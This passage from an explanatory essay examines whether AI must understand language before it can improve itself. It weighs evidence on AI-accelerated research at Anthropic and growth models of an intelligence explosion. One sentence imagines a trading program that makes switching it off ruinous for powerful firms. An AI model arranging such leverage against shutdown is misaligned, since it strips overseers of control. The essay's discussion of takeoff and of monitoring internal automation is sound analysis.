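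METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share applies to the extra speed, research would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI raised that to 2, a further factor of about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate does not clearly contradict the system card. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that it understated the acceleration.

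The doubling calls for some caution. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this as a general problem, finding that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

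Staff surveys produce much larger numbers. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 in informal polls in October. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher guessed, with low confidence, that employees were really working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times in research engineering. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such questions. In November it considered the October polls very weak evidence too. Even an accurate answer would describe only one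 person's work, and a company in which everyone codes 12 times as fast may still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

For premise 5, how AI helped matters more than the exact figure. METR heard that the gains came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, with some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the finding in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further. There is now fairly good evidence that machines that program well speed up AI research when people do the rest of the job, but nobody has yet shown that such a machine can advance the field by itself.

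### Hall's community of researchers

Human researchers do not advance their fields alone either. Hall's case for unlimited improvement rested mainly on the scientific community, which outlives its members and can correct their biases. He thought an individual mind might fall just short of being able to improve without limit. Even a machine that learned quickly and never aged might become so fixed in its ways of thinking that it stopped finding anything new.

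Hall also thought that people rely on remembered and copied skills almost all the time. He considered human creativity very slight but, combined with imitation, enough to build up a stock of knowledge over centuries. He contrasted modern humans with Neanderthals, who had larger brains but whose technology, by his account, stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. He inferred that Neanderthals had more specialised minds. But he also said that nobody knew whether they had language, and their technology might instead have stayed the same because they were poor at passing on discoveries. Hall acknowledged that the archaeology he used was already dated, so the example is only suggestive.

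If Hall is right about communities, a self-improving system needs more than programming skill. Its discoveries also have to reach others who can question them and build on the useful ones. Human researchers share and question discoveries through papers, talks and arguments, which require a lot of ordinary language.

Machines can also communicate by sending each other programs, proofs, tables of results or copies of their entire memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive worked partly this way, since each new agent inherited its parent's code. But code preserves what worked more readily than why it worked. If a method failed because somebody mislabelled the data, a researcher who knows the reason will try it again, while one who sees only the low score will not. A community of machines would therefore need some way to record reasons and doubts, which could be a compact notation of the kind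 Lemmer-Webber imagined and need not resemble English. The machines would need English only to read human research or to deal with the people who control the computers.

By August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is as many workers as a large research field has, but they probably aren't a community in Hall's sense. Agents that run on the same few models have learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes. Giving them different instructions may help, but it won't produce the independent outlook of someone like Wegener, whose whole profession thought he was wrong. Systems developed separately, without human text, might differ more from one another, but they would lack the centuries of accumulated results that the 30,000 agents started with.

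### What fluent systems still lack

The systems at Anthropic and OpenAI read papers, follow vague requests and write clear English, so their remaining weakness in choosing questions and judging results can't be due to a lack of language. This counts against the LessWrong participant's view that a system had to solve natural language before it could improve itself substantially, if the view means that solving language is the decisive step. The dates also count against it. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation in 2022, yet it made the STOP improver worse in 2023, and the acceleration that METR measured began only around October 2025. Something other than fluency changed in between, most likely programming skill and the ability to keep working on a long task.

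Every system in these figures learned from human text, so the figures don't show whether a system without language could have come as far. Language also contributes at steps where its role is easy to overlook. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a repair. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days a person would normally have needed.

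Most of that search required no English. A system like Friedenbach's could have changed the settings one by one and checked which jobs failed. But somebody would first have had to describe the fault in the system's restricted language, list the settings it was allowed to change and define what counted as a repair. Writing that description might have taken an engineer facing thousands of failed jobs much of the two hours.

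## How the answer changes estimates of growth

A system that does not understand human language might start to improve itself sooner than one that does, because its builders have less to build first. But an earlier start does not imply faster growth, and fast growth may or may not be easy to predict. Whether language must come first therefore matters separately for estimates of when self-improvement can start, how fast it proceeds, and how much warning people get.

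### Bostrom's ratio and the unread library

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary and discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, says he considered three speeds at which machine intelligence might rise from human level to far beyond it. A slow rise would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast rise was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

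Much of his argument depends on what he called crossover, the point after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. The summary uses Google's search engine to show how far an ordinary product is from that point. Suppose Google makes the search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10% improvement would make the company almost 10% more productive. A program that doesn't understand language could reach crossover early in a narrow job, such as speeding up its own code, and still be far from it in AI research as a whole.

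Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low for content, his term for the knowledge a system holds. People have already written down an enormous amount, and a machine that could understand it could read it very quickly, a situation known as the content overhang. Some members of the reading group doubted that the overhang would still exist when it was needed. They asked why a system that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. One participant suggested that the ability to read might arrive suddenly, because less intelligent systems cannot read at all, but admitted that the suddenness would then need explaining.

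In Friedenbach's design, the library stays untouched at first because his builders deliberately leave out the ability to read, which the system must then rebuild. Language models learned to read first and used up much of the overhang before they could do any useful research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

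A system that improves its own programs before it understands language would start sooner but from a lower level of ability, and it might make a large jump when it learned to read. A system that learned to read first would start later and from a higher level, because it would already have made most of that jump. Which system is further ahead after a few years depends on how a system's current ability affects its rate of growth.

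### When growth accelerates

Economists who study the question usually begin with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both use versions of it. In its simplest form, capability A grows according to

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·E^λ

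Here E is research effort and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find the next improvement as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

g = k·E^λ / A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio, which is effort divided by difficulty. If effort stays constant, growth slows because each improvement leaves harder ones to find. Human research fields have kept up their pace mostly by adding people.

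If machines do all the research, so that E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, the growth rate rises if the returns parameter r = λ/β is greater than 1, stays the same if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1, though the system still keeps improving. If research effort keeps doubling at regular intervals, capability eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort. With r = 1.5, for example, capability is multiplied by about 2.8 each time effort doubles.

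Most research still involves people, which changes the condition. Let H be human effort, which stays fixed, and let

E = A^p·H^(1−p)

The exponent p is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(pλ−β), so growth accelerates only if p·r is greater than 1. This requires p to exceed two thirds if r is 1.5, or 0.83 if r is 1.2. If r is 1 or less, growth cannot accelerate even when p is 1 and people contribute nothing. The share of a company's code that AI writes does not measure p, because other work may be limiting the research.

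A system without human language would probably have a lower p than a similar system that could read, because it could not use published work or talk to the people who run the experiments. If r is 1.5 and p is 0.5 while the system knows only code, their product is 0.75 and growth slows as the system improves. If learning to read raised p to 0.8, the product would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate instead.

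An invented example shows roughly how much a head start matters. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, and let machines do all the research, an assumption that favors a system without language. That system starts with a capability of 1, grows at 20% a year at first, and reaches about 1.9 after three years. If reading the human library makes a system ten times as capable, a system that reads first and starts three years later begins at 10, more than five times the early starter's capability at that point. Without reading, the early starter would need a little over nine years in all to reach 10.

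If the early starter learns to read at the end of the third year and gets the same tenfold gain, it reaches about 19 and takes the lead. Its growth rate also rises by about 58%, a factor of 10^0.2. If the two exponents are swapped, so that r falls to two thirds, the same tenfold gain reduces the percentage growth rate by about 37%, because the system has already made the easier improvements. In both cases, when the system learns to read matters much more than the three-year head start.

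### Work that machines cannot replace

The formula with p makes the questionable assumption that machine effort can make up for any shortage of human effort. If p is one half and the same few people are involved, making the system 100 times as capable raises total effort tenfold, and making it 10,000 times as capable raises total effort a hundredfold.

Suppose instead that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Every experiment needs code and somebody to decide what the result means, and extra code can't replace that decision. Amdahl's law then gives the overall speedup. Doing half the work ten times as fast makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doing 90% of it ten times as fast makes research 5.3 times as fast. Even if those tasks took no time, the overall speedups would be only 2 and 10 times, respectively.

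Once effort reaches such a ceiling, E stops rising while A^β continues to rise, so the growth rate falls however large r is. Acceleration can last only if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks.

The two models therefore differ on whether one kind of work can replace another. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which one task can only partly replace another. Its elasticity of substitution is 0.61, where 0 means fixed proportions and 1 gives the formula with p.

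This raises the ceilings considerably but doesn't remove them. If AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research capacity in this model can rise to about 6 times its level without AI, instead of 2 times. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times instead of 10.

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration lasts only if two returns are each greater than 1. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research raises the amount of work that AI does with a given amount of computing power. Capability returns measure how quickly research lifts the ceiling by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In his simulations, which used values drawn from the uncertain inputs, 49% produced a self-sustaining acceleration. The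 share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% figure is close to one half mostly because anyone knows so little about efficiency progress. It is not an overall probability, because the model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers and leaves out what experiments and training need.

The high estimates of capability returns are based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and the systems METR tested had all learned English. A system that never learned language might automate all the tasks that involve only code and then stop, because the others would still need a person. In Tadepalli's model, capability returns are zero if the share of human-only tasks stops shrinking. Growth must then eventually slow down, even if the system continues to use its computing power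 more efficiently. The system would have to learn language to avoid this slowdown, so premise 4 is a condition for sustained growth as well as for general ability.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used historical data from computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models to estimate how much progress a given increase in research effort produced. Their central estimates for the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges around them include values below 1. They warn that the available measures of research inputs and results are very imperfect.

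Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated from those central estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and there were no other bottlenecks. They say this possibility deserves preparation, but acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary.

Cunningham and colleagues use a lower value of about 1. On their figures, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments both roughly triple. Efficiency therefore grows about as fast as the research inputs, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.

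The result depends heavily on the estimate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 2.5 times a year, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, and another of 10 times a year, for the whole development process. If effort tripled each year, the first estimate would give an r of about 0.8, which implies slowing growth, and the second would give about 2.1, which implies accelerating growth. Part of this difference may arise because the estimates cover different periods and stages of training.

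A value measured on human researchers also may not apply to machines. Copies of one model tend to duplicate one another's ideas, which lowers λ. In the invented example, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce r from 1.5 to 1 and end the acceleration. But copies, unlike people, can share everything they have learned, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

None of these studies estimates r for a program that rewrites itself without knowing any language. The data on reinforcement learning are probably the closest, since that field includes much of the work on games, but people made those improvements, and they read one another's papers.

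### The dispute over computing power

Even if r is above 1, researchers who think faster may end up waiting for computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, labour and computing power can readily replace each other. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced systems, progress requires both. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

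The choice depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If a new training method has to be tested at nearly full size, experiments get more expensive as models grow, and new ideas are of little use without enough computers to test them. If small experiments predict the results of large ones, a company can test many more ideas with the computers it has. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that these may be of little use for predicting results at the largest scales.

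Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem that concerns training. In the past, many better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. They give an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training computing power T:

C = min(A, T)·T

If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until someone buys more computers. This limit would stop a software explosion fairly soon. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their companies were buying more computing power every year and wanted to use it. If the supply had been fixed, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

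A program that works only on exact goals avoids part of this problem, because it can time a sorting routine or check a proof in a fraction of a second. But such goals may leave little room for improvement. If code already uses half of what a chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Friedenbach's basement team could have tested thousands of such changes on cheap machines and still have needed a data centre to learn whether the system had become more intelligent.

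### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether current systems improve AI research enough to keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. By their figures, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. This condition has the same form as p·r > 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

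Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with the fourfold productivity gain reported in Anthropic's staff survey. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Spread over those 16 points, the gain comes to about 9% a point. In the simpler model, p is about 0.56 and r is 1, so their product is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not strong enough over that period to sustain an acceleration.

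The 9% is probably too high, given the doubts about that survey. If the true gain were 1.55 times, as the Redwood Research estimate suggested, the return would be less than 3% per point.

But the 15% threshold may also be too high, since it assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a return of 9% would exceed it. The calculation also averages over more than a year in which the models improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the return is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a METR note about the paper (2026), two of its authors said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

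METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace does not settle the question, because a company can move twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on hiring more people and buying more chips to maintain that pace.

The paper also distinguishes two kinds of ability that Friedenbach's proposal treats as one. The feedback loop needs only narrow capability, meaning whatever helps find better algorithms. Broad capability, which matters to the rest of the economy, may improve much more slowly if it depends on data that are hard to obtain. A system without language is an extreme case, because it might become very good at optimising programs but remain useless for nearly everything else.

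Such a system could also have a growth spurt that stops. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that depends on two algorithms whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts start at 2, overall efficiency is 1. If AI improves only the second part, overall efficiency approaches 2 but never passes it. An observer would see rapid progress during the spurt and might expect it to continue. A program that could optimise code but could not improve the choice of training data might follow this pattern quite closely.

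More computing power can raise such limits, and companies can buy it with what their systems earn. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It is slower than a software loop because data centres take a long time to build. It also favours systems that understand language, since more customers will pay for a machine they can talk to. A program without language could earn money by trading shares or designing chips, but its owners would have fewer ways to finance more computing power.

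### Coders before researchers

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides AI progress into milestones. It starts with a superhuman coder, a system better than the best human programmers at the coding involved in AI research. A superhuman AI researcher comes later because it also has to choose good experiments and interpret the results. The forecast continues to systems far beyond human ability in every field.

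For each gap, the forecasters estimate how long people would need to cross it without further help from AI, then adjust for how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need four years to cross the gap between coder and researcher, and the coder makes research five times as fast, crossing it takes about ten months. If judging experiments is the bottleneck and the coder makes research only 1.5 times as fast, it takes two years and eight months.

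Whether a system learns language before it starts improving itself matters for Friedenbach's claim. A system without language might reach something like the first milestone, at least for tasks with exact specifications, but much of what separates the first milestone from the second is reading, judgement and work with other people. The gap between the milestones will be longer if the system also has to learn language during it, which language models have already done.

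The forecast gives a useful reason not to treat automated coding as the end of the process. However, its results depend on informed judgements about how long people would take to do things that nobody has done, and about how much systems that did not yet exist would speed up the work.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Much of this dispute began in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on a blog they shared. They later debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky thought that growth could be local and sudden. One project might find a good enough design for a mind, which could then improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. He thought most of the gain would come from design insights, which a small group could have.

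Hanson also thought that machine intelligence could make growth much faster, but he expected the whole economy to take part. He thought progress usually comes from many small innovations by different people, who trade with one another and copy what works, so a project that stopped trading would have to produce everything for itself and would fall behind. He put more weight than Yudkowsky did on how much a mind knows, and saw Lenat's Cyc as a sensible attempt to supply that knowledge.

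According to *Superintelligence 6*, Hanson asked why the argument for an explosion had not applied to earlier tools that helped make better tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, an inventor who proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve themselves. Engelbart's ideas helped shape modern computing, but his group did not outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky could answer that people still did the thinking, so the tools improved only a small part of the loop, much like Google's search engine. The dispute is then about how large p has to be and whether a single project can reach that value first.

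The growth equation partly supports both men's positions. If p·r is above 1, the leading system has the higher percentage growth rate, so a small lead gets bigger. If p·r is below 1, the systems behind have the higher rate and tend to catch up. Both results assume that each project keeps its discoveries to itself. If improvements spread quickly, everyone's capability rises together, and the industry as a whole might meet the conditions for acceleration even if no single company could meet them with its own discoveries.

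Whether language comes first also affects the dispute. A project that needs only code, a few insights and a computer could happen in Friedenbach's basement, and its rivals might not know about it. A system that needs a large part of what people have written relies on a resource many others can also use, and it may need a great deal of money. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies now invest more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

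Events so far fit Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies have built similar systems with similar methods, and they have needed many suppliers and vast amounts of other people's writing. But by their own figures, no company has yet met Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and the part of Yudkowsky's argument about sudden growth applies only after a company has met that condition or something like it.

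### Who would notice

People tend to judge a machine's intelligence by talking to it. A program that could rewrite its own search procedures but could not hold a conversation would look less impressive than a simple chatbot. It would fail most benchmarks, because their questions are in English, and it would have few users to report that it had improved. The only improvement its builders noticed might be that some programs ran faster each month.

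According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom worried that people might make a similar mistake by regarding every system below human level as stupid and failing to notice how quickly one of them was improving. The system in the invented example would be easy to overlook for years while its capability rose from 1 to 1.9. If it then learned to read and became ten times as capable, outsiders might see a sudden leap, although much of the preparation had already taken place.

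The answer matters most if the system can become powerful before it learns language. If p·r stays below 1 until it learns language, its early growth slows, and the period when it goes unnoticed is less dangerous than it sounds. There are exceptions, such as a trading program, imagined by one member of the reading group, that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful firms. Such a program would need great skill in one important field but very little ability to converse.

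Friedenbach's critic in *Will AGI surprise the world?* thought commercial interests would give the public warning before anyone built a complete general intelligence. People would want to sell each useful ability as soon as it worked, so many improvements in narrow AI applications would appear first. This was a good forecast. Translation, speech recognition, image generators and coding assistants all reached customers before any system could lead research, and chatbots made almost everyone aware of the progress.

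The reply is weaker against a secret project like Friedenbach's, which is not meant to sell anything. But such a project gives up the revenue, customers and outside researchers that helped the commercial systems improve, so it would probably have needed an unusually good idea to get ahead of them.

Outsiders also get less warning from commercial products about how AI is changing research inside a company. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use such systems internally before releasing them, and that a large part of AI research could be automated without outsiders seeing it. They recommend that companies report standard measurements to governments and independent auditors, including how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

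Those measurements would be just as useful for a system that had never learned English. It would still leave records of its running times, the computing power it used and how often its changes passed their tests. An auditor would have to understand programs to interpret these records, since the system could not explain its work. Language models write explanations, which makes problems easier to find, but an auditor still has to check whether an explanation matches what the model did.
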